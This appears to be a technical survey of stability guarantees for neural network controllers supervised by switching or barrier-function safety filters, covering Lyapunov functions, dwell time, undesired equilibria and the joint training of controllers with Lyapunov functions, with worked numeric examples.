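# Stability guarantees for neural controllers with a supervisor: Lyapunov stability and its weaker alternatives

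## What do a stability proof and a supervisor each promise?

A feedback controller, such as an autopilot or a thermostat, repeatedly measures a machine and computes a command from the measurement. To prove that such a loop settles at its target, control engineers use a standard method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out in his 1892 doctoral thesis. Engineers adopted it widely during the Cold War, when aerospace guidance systems contained nonlinearities that other methods could not treat.

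Engineers also train neural networks to act as controllers. A network can represent complicated control laws and still run fast on small hardware, but it normally has no proof of stability. Many designs therefore add a supervisor, a simpler component that monitors the loop and overrides the network when a preset rule calls for it. A stability proof establishes where the system ends up, whereas a supervisor usually guarantees that the system never enters certain states.

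### The loop and an example plant

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the commands still to come, determines its future motion. For a car heading towards a wall, position and speed will do. Engineers call the machine under control the *plant*. In discrete time the plant is a rule that turns the present state x and the command u into the next state x⁺:

x⁺ = f(x, u)

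A controller is a second rule, u = π(x), which picks the command from the state. Substituting π(x) for u in the first rule closes the feedback loop and gives x⁺ = f(x, π(x)). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on checking neural controllers by computer, uses this form. An *equilibrium* is a state x* that the closed loop maps to itself, so a system at x* stays there.

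The *neural controller* is a trained network that maps measurements to commands and has no stability proof. The *baseline controller* is a simpler law that engineers have analysed in full. The *supervisor* selects which controller's command reaches the plant. Other papers use different names for the two controllers. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, call them primary and backup, while Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, call them high-performance and high-assurance.

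A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of the ideas:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w

The target is x = 0. With no command and no disturbance, the state grows by a fifth at every step, so a state that starts at 1 reaches about 6.2 after ten steps. The command u cannot exceed 1 in size. The disturbance w represents gusts, friction and other unpredictable pushes, and never exceeds 0.05 in size.

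The baseline controller is u = −0.7x, clipped to the actuator's range of −1 to 1. Clipping occurs when the state is more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, from the target. Within that distance, and with no disturbance, the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, so the baseline halves the distance to the target at each step.

### Stability of an equilibrium

Lyapunov's definition makes "stays near" exact. The equilibrium at 0 is *stable* if

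for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x(0)| < δ implies |x(k)| < ε for all k ≥ 0.

Lyapunov stability means that for every tolerance ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. For the baseline, δ = ε works for any tolerance up to 1.43, because the state only shrinks.

Stability in this sense does not require the state to return to the equilibrium. For example, the loop x⁺ = x is stable even though its state never changes. *Asymptotic stability* requires that the equilibrium be stable and that x(k) also tend to 0 from every initial state within some distance η of it. If x(k) tends to 0 from every initial state, the asymptotic stability is global. In the chapters below, "strict Lyapunov stability" means asymptotic stability of one equilibrium, proved by the method described next.

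The *region of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which x(k) tends to 0. The baseline's region is finite because the command has a limit. Above 1.43 the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, which moves the state towards zero only if 1.2x − 1 < x, or x < 5. From 4, the state moves to 3.8, then 3.56, drops below 1.43 at the seventh step, and halves at each step after that. From 6, it moves to 6.2, then 6.44, and keeps growing. At 5, the full command exactly balances the plant's growth, so 5 is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Without disturbance, the region of attraction is therefore −5 < x < 5.

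Nobody can prove stability by following every possible motion for ever. Lyapunov's method replaces the motions with a *Lyapunov function* V, an energy-like quantity that meets three conditions:

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state,
- V(x⁺) < V(x) at every state except 0.

If a quantity V falls at every step and reaches its lowest value only at the target, the state converges to the target. This argument is complete for continuous functions. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful version, in which V must fall by at least a fixed positive function of the distance to the target. In continuous time, the condition that V falls becomes dV/dt < 0. All three conditions concern single states and single steps, so they can be checked without computing a trajectory.

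V = x² proves that the baseline is stable over the whole region between −5 and 5, because V falls at each step from every non-zero state there. Near the target, one step reduces V to a quarter of its value, from x² to (0.5x)² = 0.25x². Under clipping, V falls by a much smaller proportion, for example from 16 to 14.44 at x = 4.

Larger systems rarely allow such a close match, and the usual result is an estimate that lies inside the true region of attraction. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a level set, meaning all states with V(x) ≤ c, that fits inside the domain where the conditions have been verified. A motion cannot leave a level set while V is falling, because V would have to rise above c. It may leave a box of states that way and then reach states that nobody checked, so checking the decrease over a box does not prove that the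 whole box is in the region of attraction.

The Lyapunov decrease condition is hard to verify with a neural network in the loop. The condition has to hold at every state, but training and testing cover only finitely many, so Li and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot guarantee stability. Exact verification can also be intractable. Detailleur and colleagues note that deciding asymptotic stability is in general NP-hard, even when the network has a single neuron.

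### Never leaving a set, and coming back to a point

A set S is *invariant* if a system that starts in S never leaves it, that is, if x(0) in S implies x(k) in S for all k ≥ 0. Every level set of a Lyapunov function is invariant wherever the decrease holds. But an invariant set need not be a level set of a Lyapunov function, because a system can stay inside a set forever without converging to any point in it.

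Control theorists usually define safety as invariance. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to Leslie Lamport, who introduced safety for programs in 1977. A safety property, such as invariance, requires that bad events never happen, while a liveness property, such as asymptotic stability, requires that good events eventually happen. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) gives the example of an oven that must never reach 400°F, which is a safety requirement, and must settle at the chosen 200°F, which is a stability requirement.

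The example plant can have either property without the other. Suppose there is no disturbance, the network sends no command while |x| < 1, and a supervisor hands over to the baseline whenever |x| reaches 1. Starting from 0.5, the state grows to 0.6, 0.72, 0.864 and 1.037, then the baseline halves it to 0.518 and it starts growing again. The state never exceeds 1.2, so the loop is safe for any limit of 1.2 or more. But the loop is not stable, even in Lyapunov's weaker sense, because the state eventually grows past 1 from any start other than exactly 0, so no δ keeps it within ε = 1.

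The law u = −2.1x gives x⁺ = −0.9x wherever the command stays within its limit, so the target is asymptotically stable. Suppose there is a wall at −0.3, just beyond the target, and the system starts at 0.4. The next state is −0.36, so the system hits the wall before it converges.

Published proofs can be one-sided in the same way by design. *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a safety proof for a learned controller that allows V to rise while the state is well inside the set V ≤ 1, but requires V to fall again before it reaches 1. This proves that the state stays in the set, but not that it reaches the target.

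A Lyapunov function can guarantee both stability and safety if one of its level sets contains the starting state and lies within the safety limits. Ames and colleagues consider this too restrictive when only safety is needed, because it also makes every smaller level set invariant and so forbids the system from leaving those sets even when doing so is harmless. Stability of a *set* is an intermediate guarantee. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that an asymptotically stable set is always invariant, and that a system pushed out of it will return if it is still in the region of attraction.

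A system can be within its limits now and still be unable to avoid breaking them later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot avoid it. If full braking reduces speed by 1 metre per second every second, the highest speed from which the car can stop within d metres is √(2d), or 4 metres per second at 8 metres. In what follows, the *safe set* contains all states that meet the limits, including the car's state just before the crash, and the *recoverable set* contains those from which the baseline can bring the system back without breaking the limits. Terminology varies, which causes confusion. Hobbs and colleagues call the first of these the constraint set and use "safe set" for an invariant set inside it, whose size and shape depend on the controller.

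### Switching controllers or filtering commands

Supervisors predate neural controllers, and some supervise human operators. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system was designed to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, not to make it settle at a particular altitude.

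A *switching supervisor* chooses between two complete commands. In the simple version given in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), the supervisor predicts the state one step ahead under the main controller's command. It passes that command on if the predicted state lies in a chosen set, and otherwise sends the backup's command. The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this type. The rule is sound only if the backup keeps the chosen set invariant. Otherwise, the supervisor may hand over too late.

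A *safety filter* has no need to hand over control. It looks for the command closest to the network's that still meets a safety condition. Ames and colleagues write it as

minimise ½‖u − π(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where h is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary the condition lets h shrink quickly, and at the boundary it forbids any further shrinking. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, use "safety filter" for both designs, so a reader has to check whether a given filter adjusts the command or makes a yes-or-no choice.

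Suppose the safety limit for the example plant is |x| ≤ 2, the state is 1.5 and the network asks for u = 0.5. The next state would be 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3, or 2.35 with the worst disturbance, so both kinds of supervisor step in:

| Supervisor | Command sent | Next state, w = 0 | Next state, worst w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.35 |
| Switching | −1 (baseline, clipped) | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Filter | 0.15 | 1.95 | 2 |

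Both supervisors keep the state within the limit. The switch discards the network's command and moves the state well towards the target. The filter keeps as much of the command as it can and lets the state go up to the limit, where a network that keeps pushing outward can keep it indefinitely.

The sources disagree about whether switches or filters cause more wear on the hardware. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter, the rapid back-and-forth that wears out actuators, to switching, and describe filters as smooth. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a drawback of filters, since small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both effects are possible, but in the example the jump is far larger for the switch. If the network's request rises from 0.15 to 0.16, the filter changes it by 0.01 and the switch by 1.16. Jäger and colleagues also describe a third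 option, blending, which sends a weighted average of the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the baseline near the boundary. Blending gives smoother commands but is hard to certify, because the two commands may cancel each other out.

All these designs are attractive because their safety guarantee holds whatever the network does. But because the guarantee covers any network behavior, it does not ensure convergence. In *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024) add separate conditions to the filter to obtain stability.

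### What a Lyapunov proof takes for granted

**A known model.** The decrease condition contains f, so it holds for the plant only as far as the model is accurate. Hu and colleagues start without a model and identify one from data, but they assume that the true dynamics combine functions from a known list and that the data are rich enough to fix the coefficients. In the example, the baseline tolerates some model error. It still stabilises the target if the true growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.2, but at 1.8 the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.1x near the target and diverges. The disturbance also breaks the assumption, because a push of 0.05 moves the state off the target even when it has arrived there exactly. The disturbed loop can at best have ultimate boundedness, which means that the state enters a small region around the target and stays there. A supervisor's predictions usually rest on a model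 too, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a large enough mismatch invalidates its guarantees.

Detailleur and colleagues assume a fixed, memoryless network, whose command depends only on the present state. Retraining changes the network, so a Lyapunov proof for the old version no longer applies. One advantage of a supervisor, according to Hobbs and colleagues, is that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the supervisor again. But a supervisor also changes the control law as the system runs. In some designs it is *latched*, meaning that the baseline keeps control until a separate release condition holds, so the command depends on earlier events as well as the present state. Finding a Lyapunov function for each controller does not prove that the whole system is stable, because switching between two stable controllers can produce an unstable loop.

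**The target must be an equilibrium**, so the network has to output exactly the command that holds the plant at rest there. Near the target, many networks behave like a straight line, a slope plus a constant, and for the example plant the constant must be zero. Training seldom produces an exact zero, and *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) concludes that neural controllers in general do not meet the conditions for asymptotic stability. If a network matched the baseline's slope exactly but output 0.02 at x = 0, the plant would follow x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.02 and settle at x = 0.04 instead of 0.

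Designers can repair this by subtracting the network's output at the target and adding the correct command. *Constraints-Informed Neural-Laguerre Approximation of Nonlinear MPC with Application in Power Electronics* (2024) applies this constant shift only near the target, because farther away it could push the command or the state past its limits. Hu and colleagues instead build the zero into the network's architecture. Neither repair prevents a supervisor's safety filter from creating an undesired equilibrium, a resting point away from the target where the network's command and the filter's correction balance.

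## Why can a supervised loop lose stability when its parts are stable?

A stability proof for a controller applies only when that controller runs without interruption, and a supervisor interrupts it. A loop that alternates between two stable controllers can therefore diverge, and a safety filter can keep the state away from the target.

### Two stable loops that diverge together

The standard example comes from Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. The state has two components, x and y, and follows one of two linear laws, or *modes*, depending on which controller is in charge:

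- A₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1], which means dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y
- A₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1], which means dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y

Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The real part is negative, so both modes are stable. In either mode the state spirals clockwise into the origin. Each turn takes about 0.2 seconds and leaves the state at 82% of its previous size.

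Under A₁ the state spirals inward along a shrinking ellipse that is √10, or about 3.2, times as tall as it is wide. A state that starts at (1, 0) moves to (0, −3.01) in a quarter turn and then to (−0.91, 0) in the next. Its distance from the origin triples before it shrinks, but the state still converges to the origin as long as A₁ stays active. Under A₂ the ellipse has the same shape but lies on its side.

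If a supervisor uses A₂ in quadrants 1 and 3 and A₁ in quadrants 2 and 4, every quarter turn begins on the short axis of the current ellipse and ends on the long one. Moving from the short axis to the long one multiplies the size of the state by √10, and the decay reduces it by about 5%, so the state grows by a factor of 3.01 per quarter turn and 82 per full turn. If the supervisor swaps the quadrants, every quarter turn runs from the long axis to the short one and the state shrinks to 0.30 of its size, much faster than in either mode alone. Lin and Antsaklis (2009) point out in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems* that the switching rule matters as much as the modes, and that a suitable rule can even stabilise a system whose two modes are both unstable.

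### One Lyapunov function or several

The function V₁ = 10x² + y² proves that A₁ is stable, and V₂ = x² + 10y² does the same for A₂. Each function falls steadily while its own mode is active but can rise while the other mode is active.

A *common Lyapunov function* is one that decreases in every mode. If one exists, the loop is stable however often and whenever the supervisor switches. Branicky's pair cannot have one, since the loop diverges under the switching rule above. Engineers usually look for a quadratic function, V = xᵀPx with a positive definite matrix P, because they can search for P with standard numerical methods. Lin and Antsaklis show that a common quadratic function exists when the modes are stable and their matrices commute (A₁A₂ = A₂A₁).

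The loop may be stable even if the search for P fails. Lin and Antsaklis give an example equivalent to a mass on a damped spring whose stiffness jumps between 0.06 and 1.94. It has no common quadratic Lyapunov function, but a Lyapunov function pieced together from several quadratics proves that it is stable under any switching. Linear modes that are stable under arbitrary switching always have a common Lyapunov function, though it need not be quadratic.

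*Multiple Lyapunov functions* ask for less. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives each mode its own function and adds a condition on the switches: whenever mode i takes over, Vᵢ must be lower than it was when mode i last gave up control. Between those two moments Vᵢ may rise and fall freely. The diverging example breaks this condition, as its values at successive crossings of the axes show:

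| State | Mode that takes over | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A₁ | 10 | 1 |
| (0, −3.01) | A₂ | 9.05 | 90.5 |
| (−9.05, 0) | A₁ | 820 | 82 |
| (0, 27.2) | A₂ | 742 | 7,420 |

V₁ falls from 10 to 9.05 while A₁ is active. By the time A₁ takes over again, V₁ has risen to 820.

Branicky's condition gives stability in Lyapunov's sense, but not asymptotic stability. He also used it to repair an earlier theorem, whose proof had established convergence but not that the state stays near the origin on the way. The condition is hard to meet for a supervised network, because the supervisor has to hand control to the baseline when safety requires it, whatever the value of the baseline's Lyapunov function at that moment.

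### Dwell time

Switching is harmless if each mode stays active long enough for its temporary growth to die out. Suppose that in every mode

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κρᵗ‖x(0)‖,

where ‖x‖ is the size of the state, t counts steps, κ ≥ 1 allows for temporary growth, and ρ < 1 is the decay per step. If each mode stays in charge for at least τ steps, the state at one switch is at most κρ^τ times its size at the switch before. After k switches the factor is at most (κρ^τ)ᵏ, which tends to zero if κρ^τ < 1. Taking logarithms gives the *dwell time* condition:

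τ > log κ / log(1/ρ).

For κ = 10 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 21.9, so each controller must stay active for at least 22 steps. In Branicky's example, κ is √10 and the decay is e⁻ᵗ, so the dwell time must exceed 1.15 seconds, or nearly six turns, whereas the diverging rule switches every 0.05 seconds.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, prove a version that includes disturbances. If no disturbance exceeds W, and βW is the most that disturbances add to the state in any single mode, then

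‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ‖x(0)‖ + (κ/(1 − κρ^τ) + 1)βW.

The minimum dwell time is a poor choice because the formula then gives a very large bound. With κ = 10 and ρ = 0.9, a dwell time of 22 steps makes κρ^τ equal to 0.985, and the term in brackets is about 658. With 30 steps, the term is about 18. Both settings satisfy the dwell time condition, but a bound of 658 times the single-mode effect is useless for most machines.

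Nakamura and colleagues tested the condition on a two-state plant with four stabilising controllers. Alternating between two of them at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps. With κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the minimum dwell time is 6.6 steps, and they used 7. When they designed the costs to encourage frequent switching between the two controllers, removing the dwell time produced much larger states. When the costs varied randomly, the loop performed about as well without it. Tests can therefore miss the instability if they never produce a destabilising switching pattern.

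The condition can also hold on average. Lin and Antsaklis allow at most N₀ + t/τₐ switches in any interval of length t, where τₐ is the *average dwell time* and N₀ the *chatter bound*. A few quick switches are acceptable if longer gaps between other switches compensate for them.

### When the supervisor cannot wait

A dwell time conflicts with the supervisor's purpose. In the example plant of the previous chapter, x⁺ = 1.2x + u, suppose that the safety limit is 2, the state is 1, and the supervisor has just given control to a network that sends no command. The state passes the limit at the fourth step. At the ninth step it passes 5, and the baseline can no longer bring it back. A dwell time of 22 steps would prevent the supervisor from switching back to the baseline until long after that.

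A partial remedy is to delay only the return to the network. The supervisor still hands over to the baseline immediately, but the baseline must then keep control for at least τ steps. After τ steps, the state is at most κρ^τ times its size at the takeover. If the supervisor always takes over at a fixed boundary from which the baseline can recover, the state stays bounded. It may not converge, because the network can drive it back to the boundary every time.

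To guarantee convergence, the engineer also needs a limit on how much the network can enlarge the state during its turns. If the network multiplies the state by at most g in each turn, the condition becomes gκρ^τ < 1. With g = 5 and the same baseline, the minimum τ rises from 22 steps to 38. A network without a proof has no known g, κ or ρ of its own. Nakamura and colleagues assume that every candidate controller is stabilising, with known constants. In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) relax the need for a known model. They learn a separate dwell time for each mode from data, but only for linear plants and linear controllers that their algorithm designs to be stabilising.

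Delay makes the required dwell time longer. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study loops in which an AI agent selects among controllers and takes time to compute each choice. Their condition on the average dwell time is

τₐ > ln ν / (γ − cd),

where ν is the largest factor by which the Lyapunov value can jump at a switch, γ is its decay rate without delay, d is the total delay, and c measures how strongly delay weakens the decay. For their two-mode test system, ν = 2.2, γ = 0.609 and c = 2.5. The required dwell time is then 1.30 seconds without delay, 2.2 seconds with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and 7.2 seconds with a delay of 0.2. Above 0.244 seconds no dwell time satisfies the condition.

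Eslami and Yu also simulated this system over a grid of dwell times and delays and mapped where it was stable. The boundary moved steadily towards longer dwell times as the delay grew, as the formula predicts. The map supports this trend better than it supports the formula's threshold of 1.30 seconds at zero delay. They put the zero-delay boundary at about 1.2 seconds in the text and 1.35 in the map's caption. If 1.35 is right, 1.30 is too low, because a valid sufficient condition cannot place the threshold below the true boundary. The 1.30 is an estimate, since they took γ from the slowest eigenvalue of one mode instead of deriving it from a Lyapunov function.

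A network that keeps learning while it operates reduces the same margin, and Eslami and Yu account for this by subtracting a further term from γ for the speed of adaptation. They ran one case with slow adaptation, a dwell time of 4 seconds and a delay of 0.03, which converged, and another with fast adaptation, a dwell time of 0.4 seconds and a delay of 0.2, which diverged. Both outcomes match the formula, but the cases are too far apart to test where the boundary between stability and instability is.

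### Chattering and hysteresis

A supervisor often chatters when takeover and release share one threshold. Suppose that in the example plant the baseline acts whenever |x| ≥ 1, and otherwise the network sends u = 0.4. From 0.6 the state goes to 1.12, then 0.56, 1.07, 0.54 and 1.04. The supervisor switches at every step, and the command jumps between 0.4 and roughly −0.7. In continuous time, a single threshold can produce infinitely many switches in a finite time, which Branicky excludes by assumption.

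*Hysteresis* separates the threshold for taking control from the threshold for releasing it. If the baseline takes over at 1 but releases control only at 0.2 or below, it acts for three steps, the network acts for two, and the cycle repeats. The supervisor then switches twice in five steps instead of at every step.

A gap between the thresholds also produces a dwell time without a clock. Eslami and Yu consider a supervisor that computes a score from the state and selects one controller when the score reaches h and the other when it reaches −h. The score must change by 2h between switches, so if it changes by at most M per second, switches are at least 2h/M seconds apart. For a required dwell time of 1.30 seconds and M = 0.5, h must exceed 0.325.

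A safety supervisor's takeover threshold cannot move outwards past the recoverable set, so the engineer can widen the gap only by lowering the release threshold. This leaves the network in charge less often. In the example, it controls two steps in five instead of one in two. Hysteresis also only slows the switching, and the state in the example still cycles forever instead of settling at the target.

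### How a safety filter creates a resting point

A safety filter has no second controller to alternate with, but it can still prevent convergence. The version described in the previous chapter is a *control barrier function* filter, and h is its barrier function. For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate of change of h is

dh/dt = ∇h · (f(x) + g(x)u).

The command u enters this expression linearly, so finding the closest command that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −α(h) is a quadratic program, and with a single constraint it has an explicit solution. Write F(x) = f(x) + g(x)π(x) for the motion without the filter, and s(x) = ∇h · F + α(h) for the amount by which the network's command satisfies the condition. If s ≥ 0, the filter changes nothing. If s < 0, it adds the correction

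v = −s gᵀ∇h / ‖gᵀ∇h‖²,

which is the smallest change that makes the condition hold exactly.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, examine what this correction does to a controller that would otherwise reach the origin from every starting state. They prove that a point x* other than the origin is an equilibrium of the filtered loop exactly when

h(x*) = 0 and F(x*) = δ g(x*)g(x*)ᵀ∇h(x*) for some δ < 0.

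For the filter to create an *undesired equilibrium*, the state must be on the boundary of the safe set, and the unfiltered motion must push it out in exactly the direction that the filter's correction can cancel. If the filter penalises some parts of the command more than others, the same condition holds with a weighting matrix between g and gᵀ. The locations of these equilibria don't depend on α or on which h describes the safe set. Filters that include a Lyapunov constraint can also create them inside the safe set.

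Take a robot in the plane whose command is its velocity, dx/dt = u, with the controller u = −x, which drives it straight to the origin. The obstacle is a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0), so h = (x₁ − 2)² + x₂² − 1. Two boundary points are candidates, because only at (3, 0) and (1, 0) does the line to the origin run at right angles to the edge:

- At (3, 0) the unfiltered velocity is (−3, 0) and ∇h = (2, 0), so δ = −1.5. The filter cancels the whole velocity and the robot stops.
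- At (1, 0) the unfiltered velocity is (−1, 0) and ∇h = (−2, 0), so δ = 0.5. The robot is already moving away from the obstacle and the filter does nothing.

The resting point at (3, 0) is a saddle. A robot that starts on the line x₂ = 0 with x₁ > 3 approaches it and stays there. From any other safe starting point, the robot slides around the disc and reaches the origin. If θ is its angle around the disc, measured from (3, 0), then dθ/dt = 2 sin θ along the edge near that point, so a small deviation grows by a factor of e² per second. From an angle of 0.001 radians, the robot still needs 3.8 seconds to slide a quarter of the way around. Without the obstacle, it would cover nearly 98% of the distance to the origin in that time.

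Mestres and colleagues note that when the unsafe set is bounded, no safe controller can make the origin globally asymptotically stable. The best possible outcome here is a saddle, where only the global part of the guarantee fails, because the starting states that lead to the saddle form a curve with no area. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) reports an experiment with a circular obstacle and a linear controller. At first, the filtered loop had a stable resting point on the obstacle's edge, and some test runs ended there. After training that took the filter into account, every run reached the origin, which suggests that only an unstable resting point remained.

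### Stable traps, escapes and cycles

Undesired equilibria can also be stable, and then a whole region of starting states leads to them. This can happen without any obstacle. In one example from Mestres and colleagues, the robot has to stay inside a disc of radius √10 centred at (0, 2), which contains the origin. The controller is

u₁ = −5x₁ + 8x₂, u₂ = −2x₁ + 3x₂.

Without the filter, the controller is stable, with both eigenvalues at −1. At the boundary point (3, 3) it commands the velocity (9, 3), and ∇h = (−6, −2), so δ = −1.5 and the robot stops there. Nearby states converge to (3, 3). As in Branicky's example, the cause is temporary growth. The unfiltered motion from (3, 3) moves outwards before it returns, and the filter blocks that outward motion.

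Mestres and colleagues show that if every undesired equilibrium of a planar system is either stable or a saddle, there is an odd number of them around a single bounded obstacle, with one more saddle than stable points. A bounded, connected safe set has equal numbers of each. Even a convex safe set can have stable undesired equilibria, as the disc shows. They also construct a non-convex obstacle for which every stabilising linear controller leaves a stable undesired equilibrium, although a nonlinear controller might avoid it. In another of their examples, the undesired equilibria fill a segment of the boundary.

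The filtered state can also grow without limit. Consider a cart with position p, velocity v and dv/dt = u, which must satisfy v ≥ p − 1. The origin satisfies this constraint. But at p = 2 the cart must move outward at a speed of at least 1, which takes it to positions where the constraint requires a higher speed. The distance p − 1 grows at least as fast as eᵗ and exceeds 20 after three seconds. No controller that obeys the constraint can prevent this. The cause is the safe set, which contains states that no safe motion can bring back to the origin. Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear plant with fewer independent commands than state variables has some safe set of this kind.

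In three dimensions, the loop can circle for ever. Mestres and colleagues place a ball of radius 1 at (2, 0, 0) and use a stable linear system whose state rotates around the first axis as it moves towards the origin. On the far side of the ball, the filter's push away from the ball exactly balances the pull towards the origin, so the state can keep following a circle of radius 0.92 on the ball's surface.

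Some of these outcomes depend on tuning. With α(h) = ah, a larger slope a lets the state approach the boundary faster, so the filter intervenes later. Mestres and colleagues prove two benefits of a large enough slope:

- If the boundary of the safe set is bounded, all motions from a chosen bounded set of safe starting states remain bounded.
- In the plane, if the unsafe set has finitely many separate pieces, there are no limit cycles, and every bounded motion ends at an equilibrium.

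The slope cannot remove an undesired equilibrium or turn a stable one into a saddle, and it does not remove the circle around the ball. A late intervention also leaves less room for delay and model error. Using a level set of the unfiltered loop's Lyapunov function as the safe set avoids undesired equilibria altogether, because the unfiltered motion never leaves that set and the filter never acts. But this requires a stability proof for the network.

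### A filter is also a switch

For a linear plant with a linear controller and a single straight boundary, the filtered loop has two modes, one with the filter inactive and one with it active. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems and Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) derives the loop's behaviour from the matrix of the active mode. If that matrix has a positive real eigenvalue, some motions are unbounded. In the cart example with v ≥ p − 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and −a, and the eigenvalue 1 produces the growth eᵗ found above.

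A loop can still diverge when both of its modes are stable. Lawan, Carrasco and Su (2026), in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)*, analyse a known example with two masses joined by a flexible link. The loop is stable if the filter stays inactive or stays active, but it diverges because it keeps passing between the two modes. This is Branicky's mechanism, and it occurs here even though the filter's command never jumps.

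Lawan and colleagues give a test for a common quadratic Lyapunov function. It applies when the command first appears in the nth derivative of the constraint, where n is the number of state variables. Let N(s) be the characteristic polynomial of the unfiltered loop and B(s) that of the loop with the filter active. The roots of each polynomial are that loop's eigenvalues, and B(s) depends only on the filter's tuning. A common quadratic Lyapunov function exists exactly when the real part of N(iω)/B(iω) stays above a fixed positive number at every frequency ω.

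Suppose the cart must instead keep its position below a limit, and the filter's tuning gives B = s² + 2s + 1. The lightly damped controller u = −4p − 0.2v has N = s² + 0.2s + 4. The real part then has the same sign as ω⁴ − 4.6ω² + 4, which is negative at ω² = 2, so the test fails. This failure leaves stability undecided, because a common Lyapunov function that is not quadratic may exist. With more damping, u = −4p − v, the expression becomes ω⁴ − 3ω² + 4, which is always positive, so the filtered loop converges to the origin from every starting state.

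Lawan and colleagues also derive a controller for which the filter never acts, by setting N equal to B. For the cart, this controller is u = −p − 2v. It needs larger gains if the filter is tuned to act later. With four state variables, doubling the filter's rates multiplies the largest gains by up to about 16. Both analyses assume a linear controller, so they apply only to a linear approximation of a neural network. Such approximations are usually most accurate near the target, but the filter acts mostly near the boundary.

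## How close do current proofs for neural controllers come to strict Lyapunov stability?

Engineers need a Lyapunov function for the network itself to prove stability beyond the region where a linear approximation holds, and they now often train this function together with the controller. Most of the resulting proofs show that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target, which is weaker than convergence to the target. The largest plant with a proof among those discussed below has eight state variables. All of these proofs assume that the network stays in control throughout.

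### Training a controller and a Lyapunov function together

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, start from a known model of the plant and train two networks, a controller π and a candidate Lyapunov function V. Training both from random weights often fails, because an untrained controller may make the loop unstable, and an unstable loop has no Lyapunov function to learn. They therefore work in stages:

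1. They linearise the plant at the target and compute a *linear-quadratic regulator*, the linear law that minimises a weighted sum of squared state errors and squared commands. The controller network learns to imitate it.
2. They keep the controller fixed and train V until it decreases at the sampled states.
3. They train both networks together.
4. They submit the pair to a verifier. If verification fails, they add the violating states to the training data and return to stage 3.

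Stages 2 and 3 penalise every sampled state at which V fails to fall by a margin δ. The penalty is

max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ).

Random samples easily miss small areas where V rises, so the procedure also searches for counterexamples. It starts from random states, moves each one in the direction that increases V(x⁺) − V(x) fastest, and puts any state that leaves the training region back on its edge. It then adds the states where V rises to the training data. Because this search can stall where the network's output saturates and the gradient vanishes, Hu and colleagues also use a particle swarm, which needs no gradients.

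V must also be positive away from the target, and a suitable architecture can guarantee this. Ledesma Martin and Pauli obtain their best results on a pendulum by using V = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that scales every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2. For any weights, V then lies between 0.125 and 2 times the squared distance to the target, so only its decrease remains to be checked.

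A controller that behaves well in simulation can still fail formal verification. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the imitation stage with one that estimates the region of attraction from simulated motions. On a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, every training run passed the simulation test after the first stage alone, but none passed formal verification. The second stage, counterexample training, failed both tests on its own, and the two stages together passed both every time. Another option is to train on the verifier's own bounds. In their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

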